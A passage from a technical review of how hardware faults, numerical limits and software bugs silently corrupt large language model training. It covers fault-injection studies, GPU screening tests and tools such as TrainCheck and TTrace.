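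Clipping does not undo the damage to the affected weight, because Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (*m*) and its square (*v*). With the common settings *β*₁ = 0.9 and *β*₂ = 0.999, a wrong gradient clipped to 1 adds 0.1 to *m* and 0.001 to *v*. The weight first moves about three times as far as in an ordinary step, then continues in the same direction while *m* fades. Over a few dozen steps, it travels as far as it would in about 30 ordinary steps. After that it barely moves, because Adam divides updates by the square root of *v*. If the weight's usual gradient is 0.001, the inflated *v* cuts updates to about 3% of their normal size, and *v* takes about 7,000 steps to return to its usual level.

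Larger errors can do less harm than this. A float32 number cannot hold the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10^19, so a gradient value of 3 × 10^35 makes the norm infinite. The Berlin team found that clipping then multiplies every gradient by zero. All the GPUs' work in that step is lost, and the optimizer moves the weights using *m* alone, but the wrong value never enters the optimizer state. In one run with clipping turned off, a single corrupted gradient did enter the optimizer state and made *v* infinite. The affected weights permanently stopped updating, and training stalled.

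A wrong weight does not slowly fade like this. Later steps start from it, and their gradients may pull it back towards a useful value or lead training down a different path.

The Berlin team also measured how far each fault sets training back. They trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps in the most sensitive parts of the backward pass. The final losses were 0.08 to 0.12 higher than without faults. Fault-free models had reached those losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps.

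More frequent faults raised the loss more. In the 60-million-weight model, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, and 4.33 with a fault in one step in a hundred. A fault in one step in a thousand did not change the loss.

### Wrong queries and keys

Some errors in the forward pass barely change the loss but still do lasting harm. The clearest example is in attention, where the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

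Xia and colleagues trained two models of about 130 million weights for 800 to 950 steps each, starting from fault-free checkpoints. In 1% of the steps, they corrupted 100,000 values at one chosen point in one layer. They recorded the largest gap between the faulty and fault-free loss during the run and the gap at the last step. They divided both by the differences between fault-free runs.

Faults in the value vectors and in the feed-forward part of the layer caused the largest jumps in the loss, but the jumps faded. Faults in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left the largest final gaps. Faults in the normalisation outputs also left large final gaps. The pattern held in a different layer, with faults in only 0.1% of steps, and with a different number of corrupted values.

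A wrong query has little immediate effect because softmax keeps the output an average of correct values. The model attends to different tokens, but the size of the output looks normal. The Berlin team saw something similar when faults in one kernel pushed attention scores as high as 3 × 10^20 without a spike in the gradient norm. Softmax does not limit a wrong value vector in this way, so its full size passes into the layer's output.

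Xia and colleagues suggest that the harm lasts because the weights are updated from a step in which the model attended to the wrong tokens, which alters later training. That is plausible, but they measured only the remaining gap and did not test its cause. This harm is also a small part of the total damage in their tests. When they corrupted ten values at a time across the forward and backward passes, checking only the queries and keys removed about 2% of the extra loss in Llama and 7% in Qwen.

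### Real faulty machines

Ma and colleagues studied real faults instead of injecting them, using 15 machines, each with several AI chips, that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They ran the same training on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

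The first test compared the faulty machine's result for each part of a layer with the correct one, then copied the correct result to the faulty machine so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst, 2.9% of the values from the forward pass of attention were wrong, while the mildest averaged fewer than one wrong value in 100 trillion. The errors came in bursts, with long error-free stretches between them on some machines. In one machine's worst step, the wrong values in the backward pass differed from the correct ones by, on average, trillions of times the correct value.

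Next they let errors build up within a step, compared the whole gradient with the true one, and restored the correct weights afterwards. The largest difference on any of the 15 machines was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, and the median machine's largest was 0.8%. A few very wrong values can change the gradient little because it has billions of others.

Finally, the team trained a model the size of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps without correcting errors. The loss curve on every faulty machine matched that of the healthy machine, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors until about step 450, then drifted like the rest. Most machines drifted at similar speeds even though their error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption starts the drift and the shape of the training problem then drives it.

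Weight drift is therefore a poor measure of harm. When the team fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on sets of exam questions, changing the order of the training examples altered 6.7% of its answers on one set, CosmosQA. The faults altered at most 6.2% on every machine but one, where the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and accuracy fell from about 91% to zero. Loss spikes on other machines came early enough for the model to recover.

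Three of the four researchers later studied what makes training vulnerable by training a smaller model on 12 faulty machines for 5,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0005, no machine finished with a loss more than 0.17% above that of a healthy one. With a learning rate ten times higher, five machines did noticeably worse, and on one of them training collapsed. When they started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 with the same high learning rate, the largest increase in loss over a healthy machine was 0.05%. Much of the damage therefore came from the first phase of training, when the learning rate is still rising.

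One of those machines showed no errors with the smaller model but produced NaN when the team trained a model with wider layers. The team skipped the steps with NaN, but the run still collapsed after about 1,500 steps. The gradients had grown very large before the first NaN appeared.

### A fault that stays for the whole run

Tyagi and colleagues studied how a lasting defect affects a complete training run. They simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong values. They then reproduced these patterns in 7,664 training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which was faulty, and the runs varied in how often the fault appeared, when it began and which number format the model used.

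They judged the result by perplexity, a measure derived from the loss that is lower for better models. The fault-free score was 28.54, and repeated fault-free runs differed by up to 1%, so they counted a model as changed only if it fell outside that range. The results for the smaller model were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
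| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient and float16 as the least, based on how much the models varied among runs that didn't crash. The 8-bit runs crashed most often, but a crash may be the better outcome for a training team because nobody mistakes it for a good model. With a float16 fault in every step, the median perplexity was a normal 28.58, but the worst 5% of results were above 192.

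The runs went wrong in four ways. In some, the loss occasionally became NaN, the program skipped those steps, and training recovered. In others, this happened so often that the program skipped most updates and the loss climbed. A third group never produced NaN but settled at a higher loss. In the last group, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted steadily. Models in this last group, and models that had recovered from spikes, scored lower than fault-free ones on two language tests. The faults may not fully explain the lower scores, because Ma and colleagues' result for reordered training examples shows that test answers can change a good deal without any hardware fault.

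Faults in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but faults in 5% or more caused damage. Faults that began early in training did more harm than later ones, as in the tests with a high learning rate.

The location of the fault mattered more than the program's response to NaN. At high fault rates, errors in activations or in the gradients passed between layers crashed about 60% of runs. Errors in the final weight gradients did little, partly because the all-reduce averaged them with 15 correct copies. A wrong activation or gradient between layers affects much more of its replica's result before the averaging.

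This conflicts with the Berlin finding that forward faults are mostly harmless. The difference probably comes from the size of the faults. The Berlin team changed one input to a multiplication at a time, while Tyagi and colleagues corrupted whole blocks of results, as a defect in shared circuitry would.

### Two failures at ByteDance

In production, engineers see only a crash or an odd loss curve. Zheng and colleagues describe a crash in a mixture-of-experts model. The program first counts how many tokens each expert will receive and reserves memory for them. If four tokens go to two experts, for example, it might reserve space for two tokens each. It then marks which token goes to which expert and splits the data to match the counts.

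A defective GPU made an error during this process, so the counts and the data no longer agreed. Zheng and colleagues describe the count as the corrupted value, although their code sample marks the next operation, which assigns the tokens. The program crashed with a shape mismatch error a few lines later, when it tried to split the data into pieces of the wrong size. The model was not harmed, because the run stopped before the wrong numbers reached the weights.

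In the run that engineers restarted ten times from one checkpoint, training continued after each loss spike and kept saving checkpoints, any of which could contain damaged weights. Engineers eventually stopped the run and took the suspect machines offline to look for the faulty GPU.

The first visible spike may also come long after the first error. When Zheng and colleagues recorded every intermediate result on a defective GPU, wrong values appeared well before the loss changed. In another test, they altered 10% of the values in a model's tensors by 1% or 10%. The loss differed from the normal run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. They estimate that if a defect visibly moves the loss in one step out of 10,000, it would go unnoticed for about 10,000 steps and contaminate at least ten checkpoints.

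### From small experiments to large runs

These experiments were much smaller than a training run on 10,000 GPUs. The Berlin team used one GPU, Tyagi and colleagues used 16, and Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty machine, so no healthy replicas diluted the errors. A large run averages over many more replicas, which makes moderate errors in one of them less harmful than these studies suggest, but averaging does not protect against enormous errors.

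Injected faults are also harsher and more frequent than most real ones. Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits per value, which often hits the exponent, but exponent bits flipped least often in Tung and colleagues' circuit simulations. The Berlin team injected a fault about every 100 steps to get results quickly, while real occurrence rates at ByteDance went down to one in a hundred million. By Tyagi and colleagues' measure, a GPU that corrupts fewer than one step in a hundred would have no visible effect on the model's perplexity. The estimate of 30 to 40 lost steps per fault comes from the most sensitive kernels, so it is closer to a bad case than to an average.

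Other differences suggest that large runs are more vulnerable. Wider layers exposed a fault that had not shown up in a smaller model. In float16, silent faults changed the quality of 13.8% of the larger GPT-2 models, compared with 11.0% of the smaller ones. The longest pre-training test on real faulty machines lasted 5,000 steps, and a large run may take a hundred times as many. Ma and colleagues never saw a loss spike in their pre-training runs, and suggest the runs were too short or the model too small.

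Checking for errors can also make them less frequent. Ma and colleagues tested a machine that rarely made errors while they compared every part of every layer, but its gradients were wrong in every step when they checked only once per step. The extra comparisons slowed the chips, and chips make fewer errors under a lighter load. A production run keeps its chips busier than these experiments did, so its defective GPUs may make errors more often.

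In a ByteDance job on about 10,000 GPUs, Lei and colleagues recorded a clear spike in both the loss and the gradient norm while one defective GPU was in use. Averaging over thousands of healthy GPUs did not hide the error.

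## Testing the chips before and between runs

A defective GPU does the least harm if it is found before it joins a run. Operators test GPUs on arrival, again before a large job, and whenever the machines are free.

| Test | What it exercises | Usual time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-in on delivery | The whole machine under heavy load | A few days | Faults that develop later |
| Vendor diagnostics | A fixed suite of hardware checks | Several hours | Faults that need other calculations or inputs |
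| Stress test | One heavy calculation in a loop, usually matrix multiplication | Minutes to many hours | Faults in other kernels |
| Small training job with a known answer | The kernels of a real model, on fixed inputs | A few training steps, repeated | Rare faults and faults that need other inputs |
| Repeat tests on idle machines | Short versions of the tests above | Seconds to hours | Faults that begin between tests |

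### Burn-in on delivery

The manufacturer tests every chip first, but Mitra and colleagues report that factories rarely spend more than several minutes on each one. Factories also raise the voltage and temperature so that weak parts fail early. Even so, about 5,000 chips per million at Google have defects that these tests missed. The industry aims for 100 to 500 per million.

The buyer can test for longer. For one widely used type of server at Google, a few days of tests after installation found 12% of the defective machines, and tests on machines already in service found another 29%, for a total of 41%. Crashes and other suspicious events led engineers to 49%, and checks built into Google's own software found the last 10%. These figures cover defects of every kind, and a machine that crashes is easier to notice than one that silently miscalculates.

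Google's engineers also learned not to assume that a test suite was thorough just because it was finding fewer and fewer defective chips. Several times, further tests then found many more.

### Vendor diagnostics and stress tests

Operators have to stop other work on a GPU to run NVIDIA's suite, the Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), which typically takes several hours, according to Lei and colleagues. When a training job at ByteDance slowed down, Wan and colleagues found that EUD had removed a frequency setting and left GPUs running at a lower clock speed. False alarms from diagnostic tools also sent healthy machines for stress testing, though this had little effect on the cluster as a whole.

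GPU-Burn, a common stress test, puts a heavy load on the GPU with matrix multiplication but runs few kernels. Zheng and colleagues found that most of the defective GPUs they studied failed first in kernels that GPU-Burn doesn't run. PEPPA-X tries to improve on fixed workloads by searching for the inputs most likely to turn a fault into a wrong output.

Mitra and colleagues see more promise in scan tests, which load chosen bit patterns directly into a chip's circuits and compare the response with the correct one. Chip factories already use them, and Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built versions that work in a data centre. One design keeps the patterns in cheap storage outside the chip, so engineers can update them as they learn about new faults. This design added about 1% to the chip's area and power, and slowed programs by 3% when the tests ran alongside them.

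Choosing the test patterns is difficult. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one class of defects, the fault models used to choose the patterns leave more than 90% of detections unexplained, meaning that the tests found most of these defects by luck.

### Small training jobs with known answers

A small training job runs many kernels in roughly the same order as a real model. If the order of operations is fixed, any difference from a healthy GPU's result points to a fault.

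Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance uses such a job when EUD and network tests find nothing after a NaN loss. Each machine loads preset weights into a reference model with the same structure as the model in training. A typical set-up uses all eight GPUs in a machine by running two replicas, dividing the layers of each between two groups of GPUs, and splitting each matrix across two GPUs. The machine then runs one training step on a fixed input. Engineers compare the outputs and remove any machine whose result is wrong. ByteDance also developed the MiniGPT verification suite, which uses deterministic workloads to check each machine separately.

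Meta uses a looser version of this test, training a known-good model for a few steps and checking for NaN values and diverging gradients (Meta, 2025). This is simpler than a bitwise comparison but can miss small errors. In *Resilient AI*, a presentation on Meta's training systems, Rabinovitsj places a test like this at the end of the pre-run checks, after engineers replace faulty devices and test communication between machines.

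All these jobs check one set of inputs. A GPU that passes has calculated those values correctly on that occasion but may still fail on others.

### How many repetitions a test needs

A single passed test is weak evidence that a GPU is sound. Lei and colleagues tested one GPU by training nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, and saw one bad run in 50. An engineer who ran the test once would probably have returned the GPU to service.

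Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs in a row all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must fall to 0.05, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 1/50, *n* is 148.3, so the test needs 149 runs. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3/*p*.

| Occurrence rate per run | Runs needed | Time at 1 second per run | Time at 5 minutes per run |
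|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 2.5 minutes | 12 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 8 hours | 104 days |
| 0.000001% | 300 million | 9.5 years | 2,800 years |

The last row shows the lowest rate that Zheng and colleagues measured on a defective GPU. Because the rates vary so widely, they conclude that a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable basis for accepting a GPU.

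The figure of 149 is uncertain because it is based on a single failure in 50 runs. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.05% to 11%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from under 30 to nearly 6,000.

A longer run gives a fault more chances to appear, so it often makes sense to measure fault rates by running time instead of by run. Among AI chips that Google already knew to be defective, the median rate was one wrong output every 45 days of training work. A test using the same kind of work would need 136 days to have a 95% chance of catching a chip with that rate, and a one-day test would have about a 2% chance. Many defective chips fail much more often, and short tests remove those.

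The formula also assumes that the test can trigger the fault. On the GPU that failed one nanoGPT run in 50, Lei and colleagues found that matrix multiplication went wrong only for inputs in certain ranges. If a test never uses those values, *p* is zero and repeating the test will never reveal the fault. Meta therefore recommends frequent tests with random values throughout a chip's life. In a training test, an engineer can give two machines the same random inputs and compare their results, without storing a correct answer for each input.

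### Why the published coverage figures differ

ByteDance's published estimates of how many defective GPUs offline tests catch vary widely. Wan and colleagues report 70% coverage for EUD in production but don't give the number of GPUs behind the figure. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines with confirmed faults, and the tests caught two (25%).

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because diagnostics that caught 70% of faults would catch two or fewer of eight only about 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues point to earlier screening. All eight machines had passed strict stress tests before they joined the training cluster, so those tests had already screened out machines with easily detected faults. The two that failed the second time may have developed their faults later, or the first test may have missed an intermittent error. One of the two had a fault in matrix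 multiplication that all four types of check in AEGIS also caught.

The third comparison comes from Zheng and colleagues, who measured offline tests against their own replay system, SDCHunter.

| Method | Share of confirmed defective GPUs caught |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| GPU-Burn | 20% |
| PEPPA-X | 37.5% |
| SDCHunter | 100% |

The paper does not state how many GPUs the comparison covered, but the percentages are consistent with 40, of which the tests would have caught 12, 8, 15 and 40. SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs in production by then. If these are the same GPUs, SDCHunter's 100% follows from how the set was chosen, and the set would leave out any defective GPU that only another test could catch.

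The set probably also makes the offline tests look worse than they are. A GPU that fails burn-in never reaches production training, so nobody would count it as a success for the test that rejected it. But the comparison also leaves out defective GPUs that no method has caught, which makes every method look better.

Combining these tests would still leave gaps. Even if no two of them caught the same GPU, they would have found only 35 of the 40. The hardware tools also identified the wrong GPU in 40% of cases, while GPU-Burn always identified the right one. These rates must refer only to the faults each tool detected, because GPU-Burn detected just 20% of the faults.

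For planning, 70% is a reasonable upper estimate for GPUs that have never been tested. For GPUs that passed screening but later caused trouble, 20% to 40% is more realistic. All this evidence comes from one company, and other operators may see different results with other chips and tests.

### Testing machines in service

Fleetscanner and Ripple are two of Meta's three ways of finding defective machines in its fleet. Fleetscanner runs targeted tests while a server is already out of use for a repair or a firmware upgrade, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, so it covers the fleet in days. Meta (2022) compared the two after more than three years of use.

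Hardware Sentinel analyses the errors that ordinary programs raise, without running any tests, and looks for machines where those errors cluster on one processor core. Meta reports that it performs 41% better than the company's testing-based methods across several chip designs and data centres.

Google uses a similar rule for processors. It flags a core as suspect if the operating system crashes at least five times in 30 days, at least 80% of the crashes happen on that core, and they occur in at least three different places in the code. A software bug tends to cause crashes in the same place on many cores. Mitra and colleagues found that more than 70% of the flagged cores caused silent corruption, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

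The approach works less well on GPUs. Zheng and colleagues applied Hardware Sentinel to ByteDance's defective GPUs. It caught 17.5% of them but never identified the right device. Defective GPUs give such a system little to analyse, and by the time the logs show something unusual, the fault may already have corrupted the training job.

The Open Compute Project covered these methods in *Silent data corruption in AI* (2025), a paper by engineers from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on data-centre failures, cites it for the same 41% advantage of looking for unusual errors on particular cores. According to a summary in Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, the project's paper attributes silent errors to conditions including smaller transistors, changes in voltage and clock speed that leave signals less time to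 arrive, electrical noise under heavy load, and wear. Errors become more likely when several conditions coincide, such as a drop in voltage on a hot chip.

A test on a cool, lightly loaded GPU may therefore miss a fault that appears in training. *Ensuring AI Reliability* criticizes periodic maintenance tests for this reason, since they take the machine out of its normal working conditions. The article promotes a competing product, proteanTecs's chip monitors, but ByteDance's low coverage figures support the criticism. The Open Compute Project's paper treats silent corruption as unsolved and includes a section on open research questions.

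Ripple's approach is hard to copy during training because the GPUs are busy almost all the time and have little free memory. Spare machines are easier to test. ByteDance keeps standby machines to replace any that fail, and estimates that a job on 1,024 machines needs four of them. Each standby machine checks itself before it goes into a low-power state. An operator could run longer tests on these machines while they wait, without delaying the training run.

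### How much to test, and when to test again

For a 60-day run on 10,000 GPUs, testing every GPU for eight hours beforehand would take 80,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.6% of the run's total. A 24-hour test would take 1.7%. At the rate AEGIS found faulty GPUs in production, about five would prove faulty during the run. If the test caught a quarter of them, as the vendor's diagnostics did on machines that had already passed screening, it would remove about one.

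Testing for 24 hours instead of eight helps only with some faults. If a fault appears on average once an hour, eight hours of testing will almost certainly reveal it. If it appears once a day, eight hours gives a 28% chance of catching it and 24 hours gives 63%. If it appears every 45 days, the chances are 0.7% and 2.2%. That last fault has a 74% chance of appearing during a 60-day training run, so no test of practical length can replace checks during training.

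A long test makes the most sense for new GPUs, which are unscreened and not yet needed for training. For GPUs that have already passed, several short tests with different kernels and inputs are likely to find more faults than one long loop of matrix multiplication.

GPUs need retesting because they can start to fail after months of correct operation. The failure dates at ByteDance come from too few GPUs to set an exact schedule, but they support frequent tests in the first two months and regular tests for as long as the GPU stays in service. With an interval of 45 to 60 days, like Fleetscanner's, a new fault would go undetected for three to four weeks on average, even if the test caught every fault. Training teams can also test between runs, when the machines are free.

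Some GPUs need testing sooner, including any in a machine that crashed without a clear software cause. The test should use the workload that was running when the machine crashed, if the team has kept it. A GPU should not be cleared just because it passes straight after a reboot. One of the faulty GPUs at ByteDance passed every offline test after a reboot and corrupted data again a month later.

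## Checking the training program for software and numerical errors

A cluster can train a wrong model even if every GPU works correctly. The program may need more range or precision than its number format offers, or it may combine correct results incorrectly. Testing the GPUs won't reveal these errors, and replacing them won't help.

### Numerical errors on healthy chips

Overflow happens when a result exceeds the largest number a format can hold. In float16 that limit is 65,504, so 300 × 300 = 90,000 becomes infinity. Bfloat16 and float32 go up to about 3.4 × 10^38, so overflow is much rarer. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report in *Training with Confidence* (2025) that the loss exploded repeatedly when the developers of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, trained in float16. The developers reduced the problem by switching to bfloat16 and clipping the gradients.

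Underflow is the opposite of overflow and happens when a number is too close to zero for its format. The smallest positive number in float16 is about 0.00000006. A gradient of 0.00000002 is closer to zero than to that number, so the chip stores zero and the gradient has no effect on its weight.

Loss scaling, which Xia and colleagues use against bit flips, also protects small gradients from underflow. With a factor of 65,536, a gradient of 0.00000002 becomes about 0.0013, which float16 can hold. The program must then undo the scaling in float32, because float16 would round the gradient to zero. But the same factor turns a gradient of 1 into 65,536, which is just over the float16 limit. Programs therefore usually adjust the factor during the run. After an overflow, they skip the step and halve the factor, and after a long stretch without overflow, they double it. This routine can hide a defective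 GPU, because an infinity from a hardware fault triggers the same response. Teams that use loss scaling should log every skipped step and the worker where the infinity first appeared. Training in bfloat16 seldom needs loss scaling.

A NaN often follows an overflow. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For scores of 89 and 88, *e*^89 is about 4.5 × 10^38, too large for float32, so the chip divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. The correct answers are 0.73 and 0.27. Well-written programs first subtract the largest score from every score, which gives *e*^0 and *e*^−1 and the right result.

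Rounding errors don't produce special values such as NaN or infinity. If a program counts 1,000 tokens in bfloat16 by adding 1 for each token, the count stops at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. Any average that divides by this count is almost four times too large.

Eight-bit formats are coarser still. One common version has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest positive value is about 0.002. Programs therefore multiply each block of values by a factor that brings the largest one close to the format's maximum. If the largest value in a block is 0.1, a value of 0.001 is stored with an error of about 0.4%. If the block also contains a single value of 1,000, the factor has to be so small that 0.001 becomes zero, along with any other values that small.

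### Software errors

Gradient scaling errors often come from giving equal weight to averages taken over different numbers of tokens. When a batch is too large for memory, the program processes it in groups and adds up the gradients before it updates the weights. Suppose one group has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4. The average over all 100 tokens is 2.2, but a program that averages the two group losses gets 3, and each token in the small group counts nine times as much as one in the large group. A talk summary by AI Engineer (2026) describes a bug of this type. The speaker, Han of the training-software project Unsloth, attributes a 1–3% improvement in accuracy to the fix.

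A missed synchronisation leaves workers with partial results. Suppose two workers each hold a copy of a weight equal to 1 and have computed partial gradients of 3 and 5. The full gradient is 8, so simple gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 should change the weight to 0.2. If the program omits the all-reduce that sums the gradients, one copy becomes 0.7 and the other 0.5. The program does not crash, even though the copies no longer match.

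Kernels and compilers can also return wrong results. For example, a kernel that adds numbers in blocks of eight might have a bug that makes it ignore an incomplete block at the end. It would add 16 ones correctly but return 16 for 20 ones, so a test that uses only multiples of eight would pass. Compilers, which turn a program into faster code, can fail in less obvious ways. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has a compiler that reuses compiled code until certain conditions change. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which the compiler failed to check one of those conditions. If a program ran a forward pass without a backward pass in some step, the model stopped updating from then on. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that research on silent bugs has mostly covered users' code and libraries and neglected compilers.

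Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes to see where such errors come from. They took 70 from reports on GitHub, 16 from discussion forums and two from accounts of large training runs.

| Location of the cause | Share of 88 silent errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own code | 32% |
| Training framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware or driver | 12% |
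| Compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

These shares do not predict the mix of faults in a large training run. The study included only cases that someone had diagnosed and documented, which favours bugs that engineers can reproduce over intermittent faults, such as a GPU that fails once a month. Most of the reports also come from ordinary users, who make beginners' mistakes that an experienced team would avoid.

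Testing only the model before training would miss most of these errors. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a tool that performs such tests, examined 18 silent errors released by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues. Only three were within the tool's scope. The other 15 were in code around the model, such as the training loop, data loading and communication between GPUs.

### Software bugs that look like hardware faults

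OpenAI met a misleading bug of this type while training GPT-4.5, and its engineers discussed the run publicly in April 2025. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes them on a crash that occurred once in every hundred or thousand steps and was "something very easy to dismiss". They mostly used their own kernels and fell back on PyTorch's operations in rare cases that mattered little for speed. The quotations do not name the faulty operation, but two companies that sell machine-learning software identify it as torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding up numbers. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* attributes silent correctness failures to the fallback to torch.sum, and ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* describes the bug as rare but present throughout the run.

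An engineer who saw only the crashes could reasonably have suspected a defective GPU, because failures in one step out of a hundred or a thousand are well within the range of rates that Zheng and colleagues measured on faulty hardware. A bug in rarely used code can appear just as irregularly, because only unusual inputs trigger it.

Rerunning the work on another GPU helps to distinguish a software bug from a defective GPU, unless the bug depends on timing. It also helps to check which GPUs the errors began on, because a defective GPU causes errors on one device, while a software bug can cause them wherever the code runs. At the rate at which AEGIS found defective GPUs, a run on 10,000 GPUs would encounter a new one about every 11 days, so if five errors in one day begin on five different GPUs, software is much more likely to be the cause. The engineer has to find where each error began, because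 a wrong number spreads to other workers within a step and the worker that crashes may not be the one that produced it.

Software errors in communication between GPUs are especially easy to mistake for hardware faults. Among 20 silent errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced, three lost data in transfers between GPUs. All three could look like a damaged link, but two came from an incorrect system setup and one from a faulty driver, the software that controls the GPU. AEGIS, which ByteDance built to find hardware faults, has also caught a software bug.

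### TrainCheck: learning rules from correct runs

To find silent bugs, a tool needs a way to check whether a result is correct. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can do this, because the correct result depends on the function, its inputs and how a program uses it. Researchers have found several partial substitutes.

TrainCheck, built by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, learns what correct training looks like from programs that already work, such as official tutorials. It records the functions these programs call and how the model and optimizer change. It stores a short fingerprint of each tensor instead of its values, which would take too long to save.

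TrainCheck then creates candidate rules by filling in general templates with names from the recordings. For example, a rule may require two values to be equal, one event to happen during another, or certain functions to run in a fixed order. For each candidate rule, TrainCheck collects the examples where it holds and where it fails, and looks for conditions that separate them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

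One of the rules, for a model that uses tensor parallelism, shows the procedure. TrainCheck begins with the guess that any two weight tensors are equal. A simplified recording contains three of them:

| Tensor | Worker's position in the tensor-parallel group | Split across workers? | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation weight | 0 | No | 411977 |
| Layer normalisation weight | 1 | No | 411977 |
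| Feed-forward bias | 1 | Yes | 650462 |

The first two tensors match each other but not the third. The matching tensors have the same name and come from workers in different positions, and the program does not split either of them. All three tensors are on a GPU, so TrainCheck drops that condition because it does not distinguish the matching pair from the third tensor. The final rule is that two weight tensors must have equal values if they have the same name, are on workers in different tensor-parallel positions, and are both marked as unsplit.

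In the full recording, only about one in 39 pairs of weight tensors was equal. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this equality rule, yet the rule catches the bug that let copies of BLOOM's weights diverge. TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on two GPUs, whereas BLOOM was trained on 384.

In tests on the 20 reproduced errors, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one step of the bug taking effect. Monitoring the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together found two, and a tool that checks tensor shapes found one. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and pointed close to it in the other eight. Of the two errors it missed, one miscalculated the number of steps, so training stopped too early, and the other left some weights out of a checkpoint. TrainCheck does not track ordinary Python numbers or temporary variables inside a function,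 so neither bug broke a rule it could check.

How many errors TrainCheck catches depends on the example programs it learns from. Of the errors it could detect, it caught 91% on average after learning from two error-free runs of the same program with other settings, and 76% after learning from five tutorials picked at random. One bug involved a mixture-of-experts layer, and only one of the 15 tutorials available for that framework trained a model with one.

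Jiang, Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six programs of a similar kind, and below 5% with two or three. Poorly matched examples produce many more irrelevant reports. When one user's model had stopped learning, TrainCheck applied rules from a single program that trained a very different type of network. It reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant, including 26 about a function that the model never used because its design did not need it. Most of the useful reports showed that the optimizer was doing no arithmetic on the weights. The user had created the optimizer too early, and the training framework had then replaced the weights with new ones that were not registered with the optimizer. This was one of six previously unknown bugs that TrainCheck helped to find.

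Checking 100 rules usually added less than 2% to the time per training step, though it slowed two toy models by 40% and 60%. Six example programs produce about 3,000 rules, so a team has to choose which ones to check. The tests ran on at most eight GPUs, and the overhead on thousands has not been measured.

TrainCheck works on Python code and cannot trace compiled programs or what happens inside a kernel. Its fingerprints show whether two tensors differ but not by how much, so it can't check whether a value is plausible. It will usually miss a wrong matrix product, because the replicas still match after the all-reduce.

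### TTrace: comparing with a program on one device

Much of the difficulty comes from splitting the work across GPUs. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that 45.1% of the bug symptoms in its classification occur only in distributed frameworks. Because a program for one GPU is simpler and easier to trust, *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses one as the reference for checking the distributed program.

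To use TTrace, an engineer chooses a version of the model small enough for one GPU and marks how the distributed program splits each tensor. The single-GPU and distributed programs start with the same weights and process the same data for one step. TTrace saves the inputs and outputs of each part of the model, the gradients and the updated weights. It then joins the pieces from the distributed program into full tensors and compares each with the matching tensor from the single-GPU program.

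The comparison needs a tolerance because two correct programs add numbers in different orders and round differently. TTrace measures the relative difference between tensors *A* and *B* as ‖*A* − *B*‖ / ‖*A*‖, where ‖·‖ is the norm. If *A* is (3, 4) and *B* is (3, 4.05), the difference is 0.05 / 5, or 1%.

TTrace runs the reference program twice to find out how much difference is normal. In the second run, it changes the inputs by a random amount about as large as the number format's rounding error, known as machine epsilon (*ε*), which is less than 1% in bfloat16. The differences between the two runs show how much the model amplifies rounding errors at each layer, and TTrace uses them to set a separate threshold for each tensor.

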